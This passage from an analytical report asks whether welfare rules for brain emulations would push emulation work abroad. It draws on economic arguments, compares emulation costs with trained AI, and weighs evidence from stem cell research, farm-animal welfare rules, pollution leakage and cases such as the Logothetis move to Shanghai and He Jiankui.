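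Hanson doubts that any one country could prevent this through regulation. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage would put a country at a disadvantage and that business people would evade it with hidden copies of themselves. If most countries were cautious about the first emulations, the few that weren't "would soon dominate the world". According to the IEEE Spectrum article, a ban would produce a black market unless there was "global and draconian enforcement". In 1994, Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who lost out.

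It is less clear that these emulations would suffer. They could live in virtual reality without hunger or disease, and Hanson thinks slavery would earn owners little profit because wages would be near subsistence. Hanson also suggests owners could retire copies at a slow speed instead of deleting them. If cost is proportional to speed, a thousand retired copies running at a thousandth of normal speed would cost as much as one worker at normal speed.

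Hanson argues that employers would rarely use pain because they rarely use it now. In an Econlib review, Caplan objects that modern workers would quit if employers hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and the fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Caplan is surely right that free workers are poor evidence about workers who cannot leave. But he also expects operators to copy humble, docile workaholics, and such workers would need less coercion.

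In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that small groups maintain shared values more easily than large ones, in companies and nations as in nature. He also argues that copies of a single all-purpose emulation would be worse at each task than emulations trained for it. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributes to superorganisms. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live.

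This is a good objection to the claim that emulations would form enormous self-sacrificing groups, but it does little to help welfare standards, which might well forbid a contract that ends a copy's life when its money runs out. The two writers disagree about how emulations would organise themselves, but both expect permissive countries to outcompete stricter ones.

### What could stop the pressure

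Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that unregulated evolutionary dynamics would replace the values of today's governments and electorates with whatever reproduced fastest "in the very short run". They also think that asking emulations for consent would not be enough. One unusually compliant person could agree to so much copying that the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass", and developers could engineer a mind to consent to misery. A standard that addressed these problems would limit the number of copies and set minimum conditions that an emulation could not waive. Both measures would cost operators money, so competition would put pressure on them.

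Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats the problem more generally. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, but farming spread because it fed more people per acre and the larger groups won the fights over land. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition similarly produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Any one of three conditions could in principle prevent such a future.

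The first condition is a world government, which could ban a profitable practice everywhere. The second is strong multilateral coordination, which could do the same without a central authority. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, where fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and policed the arrangement themselves. The third is a strong defensive advantage. If nobody can conquer a country, it can keep its rules even if they leave it poorer, much as some foragers on remote islands kept their way of life until ships could reach them.

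None of the three guarantees protection for emulations, since a world government might not care about them. But the third exposes a gap in Shulman's argument. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons still give it considerable influence. A country with an economy a sixth the size of its rival's could also keep its welfare rules, unless the rival was both able and willing to force a change.

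Assadi shows how to use the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50 percent chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are absent. Multiplying these invented figures gives 24 percent. This minimum holds only if competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. That assumption seems too strong for the near term, because rich countries can tolerate some inefficiency. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which makes them somewhat less competitive. Assadi worries that this slack could disappear if incomes fell back to subsistence, as they do in Hanson's economy.

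### Emulations compared with trained AI

Hanson assumed in 1994 that designing AI from scratch would be very hard, and expected the era of emulations to end once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost. He later told io9 that, at the pace AI researchers were reporting, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. That forecast has held up poorly, since trained models now write software and draft memos for cents, and the era of emulations may therefore never begin.

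Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human emulation would take one to three petabytes of memory, which implies 12,500 to 37,500 AI processors with 80 gigabytes each. Rough estimates from 2026 put the number at about 20,000, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 an hour per processor. Such a system could probably run at no more than about five times human speed. The table compares the cost of a 2,000-word memo that would take a person three hours to write.

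| Who writes the memo | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Emulation at human speed | $120,000 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $24,000 |
| Senior professional at $200 an hour | $600 |
| Trained AI model | 3 to 9 cents |

These figures could easily be wrong severalfold. Nobody has run such an emulation, and the estimate of 20,000 processors assumes that modellers can leave out many of the weakest synapses without spoiling the result. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion much simpler neurons used 14,000 processors and ran about 120 times slower than a brain. Cheaper processors would not close the gap, because they would make trained AI cheaper too.

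Developers might narrow the cost gap by training a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour. If that cut the cost a thousandfold, an hour's work would cost $40. The memo would then cost less than a professional's but still over a thousand times as much as the AI model's. A network that reproduced only the behaviour would no longer be an emulation, and the case for thinking it could suffer would be weaker.

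At these prices, mistreating emulations would bring a country almost no economic advantage. If emulations produced a thousandth of its output and a welfare rule halved their productivity, the country would lose 0.05 percent of its output. Even if economies doubled every four weeks, an unregulated rival would be less than half a percent larger after a year. Hanson's wage argument also fails, because nobody would pay an emulation enough to cover its hardware when trained AI could do the job for less. Hanson told io9 that an employer could make a billion copies of one good lawyer, but those copies would need 20 trillion processors, and forecasts put the world's stock at about 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* instead argues that trained AI could lower the wages of human workers.

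The incentives are quite different for research. A drug company would want an emulated mouse because it behaves like a mouse's brain, so a language model would be no substitute. Based on neuron count, a mouse emulation would need only about 16 processors and cost around $33 an hour. Much of its scientific value would also come from running the same brain many times from the same saved state, so a limit on copies would be a real burden. But ignoring the limit would benefit one laboratory or company and hardly change the country's growth rate. The relocation condition is therefore a better guide to the research period than Shulman's argument.

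An emulation economy is still possible later. Governments might restrict trained AI while allowing emulation, or buyers might want the judgement of a particular person. Compression might also work much better than expected while preserving the brain's internal dynamics. Shulman's argument would then become relevant again in proportion to the share of output that emulations produced.

### Chomanski's case for competing protectors

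In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski imagines a child with an implant that lets one adult change its mood or kill it by pressing a button. Creating such a child would be acceptable in a world of perfectly just people but monstrous in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether it is acceptable depends on whether institutions give self-interested people a reason to behave well. An emulation is in much the same position, because its survival depends on someone who can withhold what it needs.

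Chomanski objects to the obvious remedy, a public authority that licenses operators, inspects their work and punishes abuse, because equally imperfect people would staff it. If licences brought money or prestige, interest groups would try to capture the authority. Studies of child protection have found that mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether ethics boards protect research participants. Voters could in theory correct a bad regulator, but few would bother to learn how emulations were faring. The evidence on child protection is suggestive at best, since an emulation laboratory keeps far more complete records than a family does. The argument about capture is stronger, especially in a field where most of the experts would come from a pool of a few hundred people.

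Chomanski would instead let emulations choose their protectors. Those that earned an income could pay a private agency to look after their interests, and switch agencies if it served them badly. Rival agencies would have a commercial reason to look for abuse, because every badly protected emulation would be a potential customer. They might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their tax revenue by treating them well. If the emulation counted as the same person as the original, that person could sign a contract with an agency before the scan.

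This reverses the usual worry about competition between countries. But an owner who controls the hardware could block an emulation's messages, pause it when it tried to leave, or let it leave and keep a copy. Any copy that stayed would be no better off. Sandberg has proposed giving emulated people legal ownership of the hardware they run on, which would help a great deal. But a state would have to recognise and enforce that ownership, and Tennessee's law already excludes software from the meaning of "person".

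Ownership would also be worth little if computers remained easy to break into. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to be destabilising if thieves can easily take it. A stolen emulation could not switch to another protector, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison or mistreat a digital mind unseen inside a private computer.

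The cost of protection is another obstacle. In Hanson's economy wages barely cover the hardware, so an emulation that also paid for protection would have to charge more than one that didn't, and would lose work. Cheap trained AI makes this worse, because an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run could not earn enough to cover even that. Only emulations with a rich original or a generous sponsor could pay an agency. The comparison with trained AI therefore weakens the case for Chomanski's optimism about as much as the case for Shulman's pessimism.

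The first emulations will be animals. Chomanski concedes that they could not sign a contract or apply for citizenship, and doubts that animal welfare law would protect them, because the American statute has large gaps and, according to some scholars, weak enforcement. The alternative is to let other people sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. If neglect saved a laboratory $100,000 and losing a suit cost it $1 million, a one-in-ten chance of losing would cancel the saving.

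One drawback is that people who profit from finding abuse would also profit if it continued. Chomanski suggests that companies selling liability insurance to operators could help limit this temptation. An insurer would presumably also charge careful laboratories less, which would reward good treatment even where nobody sued.

Third-party suits are the most promising of these proposals for an emulated mouse, because the mouse doesn't have to earn money or move. But they require a law that defines abuse and lets outsiders sue, and plaintiffs would need a way to see an operator's records. Governments could narrow the definition of abuse to attract research. Chomanski raises this possibility in a footnote, calls it a "race to the bottom", and admits to having no solution.

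## Statistical studies of whether strict rules move activity abroad

The closest evidence on whether an emulation welfare rule would drive work abroad comes from stem cell research, farming and polluting industry. Economists have measured what happened in these fields when one country's rules became stricter than its neighbours', and they mostly found modest movement. But most of the activity they studied relied on barns, heavy machinery or a particular group of colleagues, none of which is needed to run a finished emulation.

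### Job offers and moves among stem cell scientists

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys an early embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Companies, states and donors could still legally fund work on newer lines, so the policy is a good test case for rules that apply only to public money.

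Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 stem cell scientists in the United States and 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields. Among laboratory heads, 34 percent of the stem cell group thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Stem cell laboratory heads in states with restrictive laws also rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after controlling for age, tenure and anything that made those states unattractive to all biologists. The comparison between states is more persuasive, because excitement about a new field would make scientists in every state more likely to move.

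Levine reported on job offers separately, in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had an offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad, according to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). But BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* pointed out that there were too few foreign offers for firm conclusions, and scientists who receive offers do not necessarily move. Only about a third of the scientists Levine contacted gave usable answers, and those who resented the policy may have been more likely to reply.

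Few human embryonic stem cell researchers seem to have left the United States. The addresses on their papers show a rise in departures in 2003, which soon reversed. Moves to California increased after the state's voters approved $3 billion for the field in November 2004.

Colleagues probably kept many scientists where they were. When Levine asked laboratory heads what would matter most in a decision to move, 37 percent chose the strength of the network of collaborators and only 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research. Levine found in *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* that permissive policy predicted which countries stem cell scientists preferred. But China, which was permissive and investing heavily, appealed mostly to American scientists of Chinese origin.

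### American stem cell research against other countries'

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured research output instead of intentions. They counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating citing papers with a lead author in the United States from the rest. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, and the 2001 policy did not affect it. The comparison controls for anything that affected American biology in general, such as the aftermath of the September 11 attacks.

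The American position in stem cells fell sharply and then recovered:

| Period | American output relative to other countries, compared with RNA interference |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No clear difference |

These percentages are easy to misread because they can reflect foreign growth as well as American decline. Suppose American and foreign output both doubled in RNA interference, while in stem cells foreign output doubled and American output fell by a fifth. The method would show a 60 percent decline, mostly because of foreign growth. Some of the foreign growth in stem cell research might have happened anyway, since South Korea, Singapore and Israel were supporting the field.

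The recovery came mainly from leading universities and international collaboration. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities regained nearly all the lost ground after 2003, largely with private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the restricted work physically separate from anything federally funded. Researchers at other institutions had recovered only partly by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined in 2001 but not afterwards.

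Papers in this field took six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August 2001 can explain little of that year's drop. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged people. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, the American decline was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that comparison less because scientists could easily switch between the two kinds of stem cell, and if they did, the policy would have affected both.

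Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, followed the field to 2010 and found no significant overall loss. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share of papers on RNA interference, and 29 percent of papers on other stem cells. These figures cover the whole decade, so they largely hide the early dip.

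Countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan, which restricted the research itself or strongly discouraged it, did much worse. Together they had 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 25 to 28 percent in the comparison fields. Permissive countries' correspondingly larger share doesn't show that the missing work moved there, because shares must add up to 100 percent. If strict countries would have written 25 of every 100 papers, and 16 of those were never written anywhere, they would have 9 papers out of 84, or 11 percent, even though no work had moved. If permissive countries had written all 16 instead, the strict countries' share would be nearly the same, at 9 percent. The figures therefore show that restrictions on research can greatly reduce it at home, but they provide almost no estimate of how much moves abroad.

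Co-authorship is a better clue. Vakili and colleagues found that American stem cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. Scientists could evidently join work abroad without emigrating.

### Britain's ban on sow stalls

In 1999, Britain banned tethers and close-confinement stalls, in which a pregnant sow barely has room to stand up and lie down. Its pig industry then shrank to around 60 percent of its earlier size, according to Pig Progress' *United Kingdom*, and farmers most often blamed the new standards. Several other things went wrong for British pig farmers at almost the same time, though the case has become a standard warning about a country acting alone.

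The exchange rate was one factor. Teagasc, Ireland's agricultural research agency, found that pig production costs fell in Ireland, Denmark and the Netherlands between 1995 and 1999 but rose in the United Kingdom, largely because sterling had strengthened. British farmers were therefore becoming less competitive before the ban was fully in force. According to Faunalytics' *The English Pig Industry, First Report Of Session 2008-09*, a world price slump in 1998 then left even the most efficient of them with losses.

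Outbreaks of classical swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 followed. The Pig Site's *What Has Happened to the UK Pig Sector* puts slaughterings in 2001 at 16 percent below the previous year and 27 percent below 1999. These figures imply a fall of about 13 percent between 1999 and 2000, before foot-and-mouth arrived. Swine fever can explain only part of this fall because it reduced slaughtering mainly in the autumn.

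The ban itself may have been fairly cheap. The government estimated that it would cost farmers about £9 million in total, according to Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament. Farmers had eight years to comply, and many of their buildings needed replacing anyway. The estimate could well be too low, since it came from the government that introduced the ban. Still, feed makes up about 60 percent of the cost of producing a pig (The Pig Site, *A vision of pig production in the UK*), so even a moderate change in feed prices could outweigh a small compliance cost.

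Some leakage certainly occurred. One farmer recalled in Pig World that retailers had assured British farmers they would require stall-free pork. When the pound rose and Europe had a glut of pigs, retailers bought cheaper Dutch, Danish and German meat from farms that still confined their sows. Imports rose steadily from 2002, according to the industry body BPEX (2011). But the strong pound and the glut would have brought in some of this meat without the ban. The ban probably made a bad period worse, but there is little basis for blaming it for most of the decline.

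### Pork and eggs across Europe

In *The impact of animal welfare regulations on pork trade*, Ferguson, Wallenbeck and colleagues studied pork trade among 13 European countries from 1991 to 2020. For each country, they counted how many of six issues, including stalls, space and tail docking, had rules well beyond the EU minimum. Each additional strict rule was associated with a 24 percent fall in pork exports to the other countries. Imports rose by about 10 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

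Exchange rates could also distort these results. To check, Ferguson and colleagues compared pork with beef and chicken traded between the same two countries in the same year, which cancels out any currency movement that affects all three meats alike. The estimated fall in exports was still about 21 percent.

They also considered whether causation might run the other way, since a country that exports little pork has little to lose from strict rules. Using membership of animal rights organisations in 1990 to predict which countries would later tighten their rules, they estimated that each strict rule cut exports by 78 percent over the whole period. This supports a real effect, but its estimated size deserves little weight because the prediction relies on long-standing differences among only 13 countries. In a separate year-by-year analysis, the drop in exports was largest three to six years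 after a rule change and then faded.

A large fall in exports can cause little leakage. Suppose a country keeps 100 sows in stalls and exports a fifth of its pork. A ban on stalls cuts those exports by 24 percent, and foreign farms that use stalls replace all of the lost pork. About 5 sows are then in stalls abroad instead of at home. If shoppers at home keep buying domestic pork, the other 95 are better off, so leakage is about 5 percent. It would be much higher if those shoppers also switched to imports, as British farmers feared.

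Exports fell by an estimated 40 percent under the rule on housing pregnant sows. Britain's pork exports to the other 12 countries averaged $339 million a year over the period, and its imports from them averaged $2.7 billion. A 40 percent loss of those exports would be only about $140 million a year, or 5 percent of the value of imports. The ban's effect on the British herd therefore depended mainly on imports, for which the evidence is weaker. Some year-by-year results show imports rising within three years of a rule on pregnant sows, but the main analysis does not confirm this.

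Grethe (2007), in *High animal welfare standards in the EU and international trade*, had predicted a different pattern. Grethe worried that production would move to "low animal welfare havens" outside the EU, and expected the risk to be greatest in the sectors where compliance cost most. Extra costs were at most 6 percent for pig farmers, even in countries with standards well above the EU minimum. They were around 10 percent for chicken meat, and up to 20 percent for eggs once the EU banned conventional cages in 2012. Egg and chicken producers also need little land and work on an industrial scale, which should make them easier to relocate.

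Egg production has not clearly moved as predicted. Ferguson and colleagues cite earlier work by Ferguson that found cage bans in EU countries had no significant effect on egg imports. They also cite research on California, where eggs from other states replaced the production lost after a cage ban. But California required imported eggs to meet its standard too, so production did not simply shift to hens in the old cages. Cost share alone seems to be a poor guide to whether production moves. Many shoppers prefer food from their own country, which may have protected egg farmers from a cost increase that seemed likely to hurt them.

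These governments also show little sign of a race to the bottom. After Britain's ban, the EU in 2013 required group housing for most of a sow's pregnancy in every member state. Sweden, the strictest country in the data, is a partial exception. After 2017 it no longer required every piglet to stay with its mother for at least 28 days. The general rise in standards is encouraging, but EU members make many of their rules together, and governments without a common legislature may behave differently.

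### Polluting industry and misleading averages

Economists have studied the same question for pollution since at least the early 1990s. Grethe summarised the early studies, which offered little evidence that factories moved to escape environmental rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, also found only small harmful effects on trade and plant location in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were minor compared with general trends in where goods are made.

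For climate policy, a 2014 meta-analysis by Branger and Quirion estimated leakage, the share of emissions cuts offset by increases abroad, at 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent, when countries took no measures against imports. These estimates come from economic models rather than data on actual factories.

Averages like these can hide large movements. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that the American manufacturing industries with the highest pollution costs tended to be the hardest to move. A cement works, for example, is expensive to build and sells mostly to nearby customers. Most trade also took place between rich countries with similar rules, so firms had little to gain by switching between them. When they looked separately at polluting industries that could move easily, or at imports from developing countries, the economists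 found that pollution costs had a significant effect.

The same problem would arise with emulation. Suppose 95 percent of spending goes to mapping brains and building models, and 5 percent to running the finished models. If a welfare rule drove 60 percent of the runs abroad but only 1 percent of the mapping and building, about 4 percent of spending would move, and a study would probably find a small effect. Yet most of the activity that might cause suffering would have left the country.

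A rule can also affect a few projects greatly and the rest hardly at all. A laboratory studying how an emulated fly processes smells might comply with a limit on distress for almost nothing, while a company testing painkillers on an emulated mouse might have to abandon its main experiment. The average cost across the two could be modest, but only the painkiller company would have a reason to move.

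### What emulation work resembles

The table compares the cases with the stages of emulation. The entries for emulation are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Activity | Cost of the rule | Ease of moving | Reliance on scarce skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research under the US policy | Loss of one large funder for newer cell lines | Low for laboratories, higher for individual projects | High |
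| Pig farming | Up to 6% of production costs | Low, because of buildings | Low |
| Egg production | Up to 20% of production costs | Moderate | Low |
| Heavy polluting industry | Small for most firms, high for some | Low | Moderate |
| Recording from live animals | Little beyond existing animal research law | Low | High |
| Mapping a brain | Almost none | Low | High |
| Building and testing a model | Depends on the tests | Moderate | Very high |
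| Running a finished model | From a few percent to a complete ban | Very high | Low |

Recording from live animals is most like stem cell research, because it needs trained people, specialised equipment and colleagues nearby. Mapping is closer to heavy industry because of its microscopes. A mapping group would also have little reason to move, since slices of dead tissue cannot suffer and there is no emulation yet to protect. Laboratories at these two stages would probably stay even under a strict emulation standard, though they might still leave because of ordinary animal research rules.

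Model building is harder to predict. It depends heavily on a few specialists, and the stem cell surveys suggest that such people value their collaborators more than a generous government. They also have to run a model to test it, so a welfare standard could obstruct their daily work. They would probably respond as the stem cell scientists did, by finding private money or a partner abroad. But the field is so small that the best collaborators might all be in two or three places. If one leading group moved, others could follow to be near it, and a small initial effect could become a large one.

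None of the measured cases closely matches running a finished brain model. Among farm animals, the chickens Grethe discusses come closest because producers need little land, but a chicken farmer still has to build sheds and ship the meat, while the model needs only rented processors. Shoppers' preference for domestic food can help keep farming at home, but a drug company has little reason to care where an emulated mouse ran as long as the results are reliable.

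The amount of activity that moved abroad would depend heavily on the cost of the rule. If a standard only required operators to keep records and seek approval, it might add a few percent to their costs, and many would accept that to avoid trouble with funders and customers. If it prohibited an experiment, operators who wanted the result would have to go abroad or give up. For prohibited runs of a finished model, leakage could easily exceed the 14 percent average for climate policy and could plausibly exceed 50 percent.

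## Case reports of research moving to more permissive places

A case report that records what the head of a laboratory wanted to escape and what the destination offered can explain why the laboratory moved, which statistics on leakage rarely do. The most useful cases for brain emulation come from monkey neuroscience, embryo editing and brain preservation. A written rule was rarely the only cause of the move, and in the best-known case it was probably a minor one.

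### Nikos Logothetis's move from Tübingen to Shanghai

In 2014 the German animal-rights group SOKO Tierschutz planted a caretaker in the laboratory of Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. The caretaker secretly filmed about 100 hours of work, and German television later broadcast some of the footage. According to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*, it showed monkeys with metal ports in their skulls. One vomited, apparently because electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. Around 800 people protested outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats.

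In spring 2015 Logothetis announced that he would finish his approved monkey experiments and then work only with rodents. Research Professional News reported that he said this was partly because his institution had not supported him enough. The Max Planck Society (2018), which runs his institute, replied in an open letter that the decision was his alone. It said it had advised him against giving up monkeys and had paid for his legal help and security.

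Prosecutors had opened an investigation in January 2015. In 2018 it led to a penalty order, a German procedure for punishing an offence without a trial unless the defendant objects, which Logothetis did. The Max Planck Society stopped him from performing or supervising animal experiments while the case continued, though he still directed his department's research and kept substantial funding. In December 2018 the court agreed to drop the case in return for a payment, and the society restored his full functions, according to its *Statement of the MPG on the discontinuation of proceedings against Nikos Logothetis* (2019).

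Logothetis announced the move a year later, in January 2020, and took his whole team to Shanghai in 2021. There he runs the International Center for Primate Brain Research, which he set up with the Chinese neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming. Speaking of Research (2020), a group that defends animal experiments, reproduced remarks he made to *Science*, in which he praised Chinese gene-editing groups and said that the authorities and the public in China accepted monkey research much more readily than Europeans did. The new building was to hold up to 6,000 primates. CEBSIT's *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (2026) reports that, when he accepted a Chinese Academy of Sciences award in 2026, he said it was easier to assemble a multidisciplinary team in China. The earlier remarks are probably better evidence, because people accepting a prize from their hosts tend to be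 polite.

German law does not seem to have forced him out. A final judgment in 2014 had found similar experiments in Bremen lawful, as DW noted, and his employer wanted him to continue his monkey research. Lack of money is also a poor explanation, because the society was paying for a new rodent facility he had asked for. The campaign is the most likely reason he gave up monkey research in 2015, and the prosecution must have made Germany less attractive. But both were largely over by 2020, so something else probably determined when he left.

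The supply of animals is one possible reason for such moves. The Economist reported in 2021 that several Chinese and Japanese laboratories kept lines of genetically modified monkeys and that no American or European laboratory did. Price also differed. Around 2016, a research monkey cost about $6,000 to buy and $20 a day to keep in the United States, compared with $1,000 and $5 in China. Over five years, that comes to roughly $42,500 per animal in the United States and $10,100 in China.

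His age may have mattered too. Leopoldina's *Curriculum Vitae Professor Dr Nikos K. Logothetis* gives his date of birth as November 1950, so he was 69 when he announced the move and close to the end of a normal German career. Wolfgang Baumeister, another longtime Max Planck director, had gone to ShanghaiTech University in 2019, and Briefly's *Why I moved my research to China from Germany* mentions mandatory retirement when discussing such moves. Baumeister makes three-dimensional images of molecules, so rules on monkey research did not drive his move.

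Without the campaign, Logothetis would probably have kept experimenting on monkeys in Tübingen until he retired, and he might still have gone to Shanghai afterwards. He would probably have spent those last years on rodents if Shanghai had not made its offer, so the move undid some of what the campaigners had achieved. Not all 6,000 places in the new building count as leakage, however, because China was expanding its primate research with or without him.

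The case is a weak precedent for emulation because Logothetis was responding to public hostility at least as much as to a rule. Campaigners would find it much harder to draw a crowd of 800 over an emulated mouse, since they would have no animal to film unless someone rendered one.

Paperwork mattered more to Anna Wang Roe, who studied monkey brains at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. She estimated that her team spent a quarter of its time on the records that American rules required for each drug it gave an animal. She left to direct a new institute at Zhejiang University, but the university had also given her a budget of $25 million over five years, so it is hard to say whether lighter rules alone would have persuaded her to move. The spinal-injury researcher Grégoire Courtine stayed in Switzerland, where he kept a smaller programme at Fribourg, and flew to Beijing almost every month to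 operate on monkeys. An emulation laboratory could divide its work between countries in the same way without its researchers having to travel.

### Monkey research since 2020

Monkey research in Europe was shrinking well before Logothetis left. Zimmer reports in *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal* that the number of monkeys used in the European Union fell from nearly 10,000 in 2008 to about 6,000 in 2011. Stefan Treue, who directs the German Primate Center in Göttingen, warned that much of the work would move abroad. Chinese research grew over roughly the same period, but The Economist attributed most of the growth in East Asia to domestic programmes. If China would have built those programmes anyway, research could have shrunk in Europe and grown in China with very little work moving between them.

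The United States has also begun to cut back on animal research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention closed its monkey research programme (The Transmitter, *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?*, 2026). In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, said it would reduce the use of animals in the research it pays for. It then approached the Oregon National Primate Research Center about becoming an animal sanctuary. In July 2026 the centre's host university voted instead to shrink its colony of 4,500 monkeys, about 5 percent of the country's research primates (Templeton, *OHSU board greenlights plan for fewer monkeys in research, investments in alternatives*, 2026). Under the plan, the centre would also stop supplying monkeys to other American laboratories (EARA, *Oregon votes to downsize its primate centre*), which could affect many more experiments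 than its own.

American institutions have mostly responded without leaving. Some of the Oregon scientists campaigned against the sanctuary. Two other centres removed "primate" from their names. A representative of the one in Washington state said that funding decisions seemed to depend on single words, according to The Transmitter's *Two primate centers drop primate from their name*. The policy has also been less strict in practice than its announcement suggested. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, complains in its November article *No More Monkey Labs* (2026) that NIH funding decisions don't match the stated aim.

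China is meanwhile building up its primate facilities. In September 2025 scientists met in Shanghai to launch a 25-year project to map primate brains, including human ones, which will draw on laboratories in two dozen countries, according to Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025). Foreign scientists can contribute to such a project from home, as American stem cell scientists did when they worked with partners abroad. In *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds*, McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 scientists who had left American institutions for full-time posts in China since the start of 2024. But their list covers every field from mathematics to nuclear physics, and they link the trend to budget cuts and scrutiny of foreign researchers. Nobody appears to have documented a monkey laboratory that moved to China because of the cuts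 of 2025 and 2026. It may be too early for such a case, since Logothetis moved to Shanghai about six years after the first broadcast.

The monkey trade offers clearer evidence of displacement than the movement of scientists. India supplied most American laboratories until 1978, when its prime minister banned exports of rhesus monkeys, partly out of concern for the animals. ChinaTalk's *The Monkey Supply Chain* recounts how China then took over much of the trade. In 2020 China stopped most exports too, officially to limit the spread of disease from wildlife. American laboratories ran short, and The Economist reported that the alternative suppliers in Vietnam and Cambodia relied more on animals caught in the wild, which suffer more and make worse research subjects. A restriction in one country can therefore leave the animals still used worse off, even if it reduces their number. The same could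 happen with emulations if a careful operator stopped offering painful runs and its customers went to a careless one.

### He Jiankui and ethics dumping

The animal-rights group PETA accused Logothetis of "ethics dumping" and asked the *Journal of Neurophysiology* to reject papers on his work in China. The European Commission uses the term for research that European organisations carry out elsewhere in ways that Europe would not accept. Speaking of Research objected that the Commission's examples, such as experiments without ethical approval, do not fit Chinese animal laboratories. That seems right, but whether the broader definition applies could depend on the experiment. German authorities had approved Logothetis's earlier work but might well refuse to let him breed monkeys with engineered brain disorders. The journal's editor declined to bar a whole country and said that the same ethical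 criteria applied to authors everywhere.

The case of the first gene-edited babies fits the charge better in some ways and worse in others. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV normally needs to infect cells. A third child with an edited genome was born in 2019.

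He Jiankui had trained at Rice and Stanford universities, and several American scientists knew something of his plans. Journalists reported that Michael Deem, his doctoral supervisor at Rice, was present when some of the parents consented. Deem's lawyers denied that he had taken part in research on people. Stanford investigated its own faculty members and cleared them. Since 2015 Congress had barred the American drug regulator from considering applications for such experiments. An American who joined the project would therefore have been doing in China what he could not do at home, which is close to the Commission's definition. He Jiankui, however, was a Chinese scientist with a laboratory in his own country. He did not move to escape a foreign rule, and would quite possibly have gone ahead without foreign help.

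China was also less permissive than its reputation suggested. Health ministry guidelines from 2003 already forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and a court later found that He Jiankui's team had forged its ethical approval. But the guidelines carried no criminal penalty, and nobody was checking. A country could likewise have strict emulation standards on paper and still attract runs that other countries had banned.

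China responded quickly by the standards of legislation. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific law against implanting an edited embryo. An amendment to the criminal code made it a crime from March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that again ruled out clinical use of edited embryos.

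This is good evidence that a permissive place can raise its standards after a scandal, which we would not expect in a simple race to the bottom. But China gave up little. Most countries with relevant laws already banned the practice, nobody was earning money from it, and the experiment had embarrassed China's government and scientists internationally. Monkey research is different because China values the results, and years of foreign criticism have not led it to cut back. A scandal over an emulated mouse would probably prompt new rules only where the government didn't much want the research. The public also had healthy, named babies to react to in the twins' case, and would have much less to react to if an operator mistreated an emulation and then deleted it.

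### Nectome and assisted-dying law

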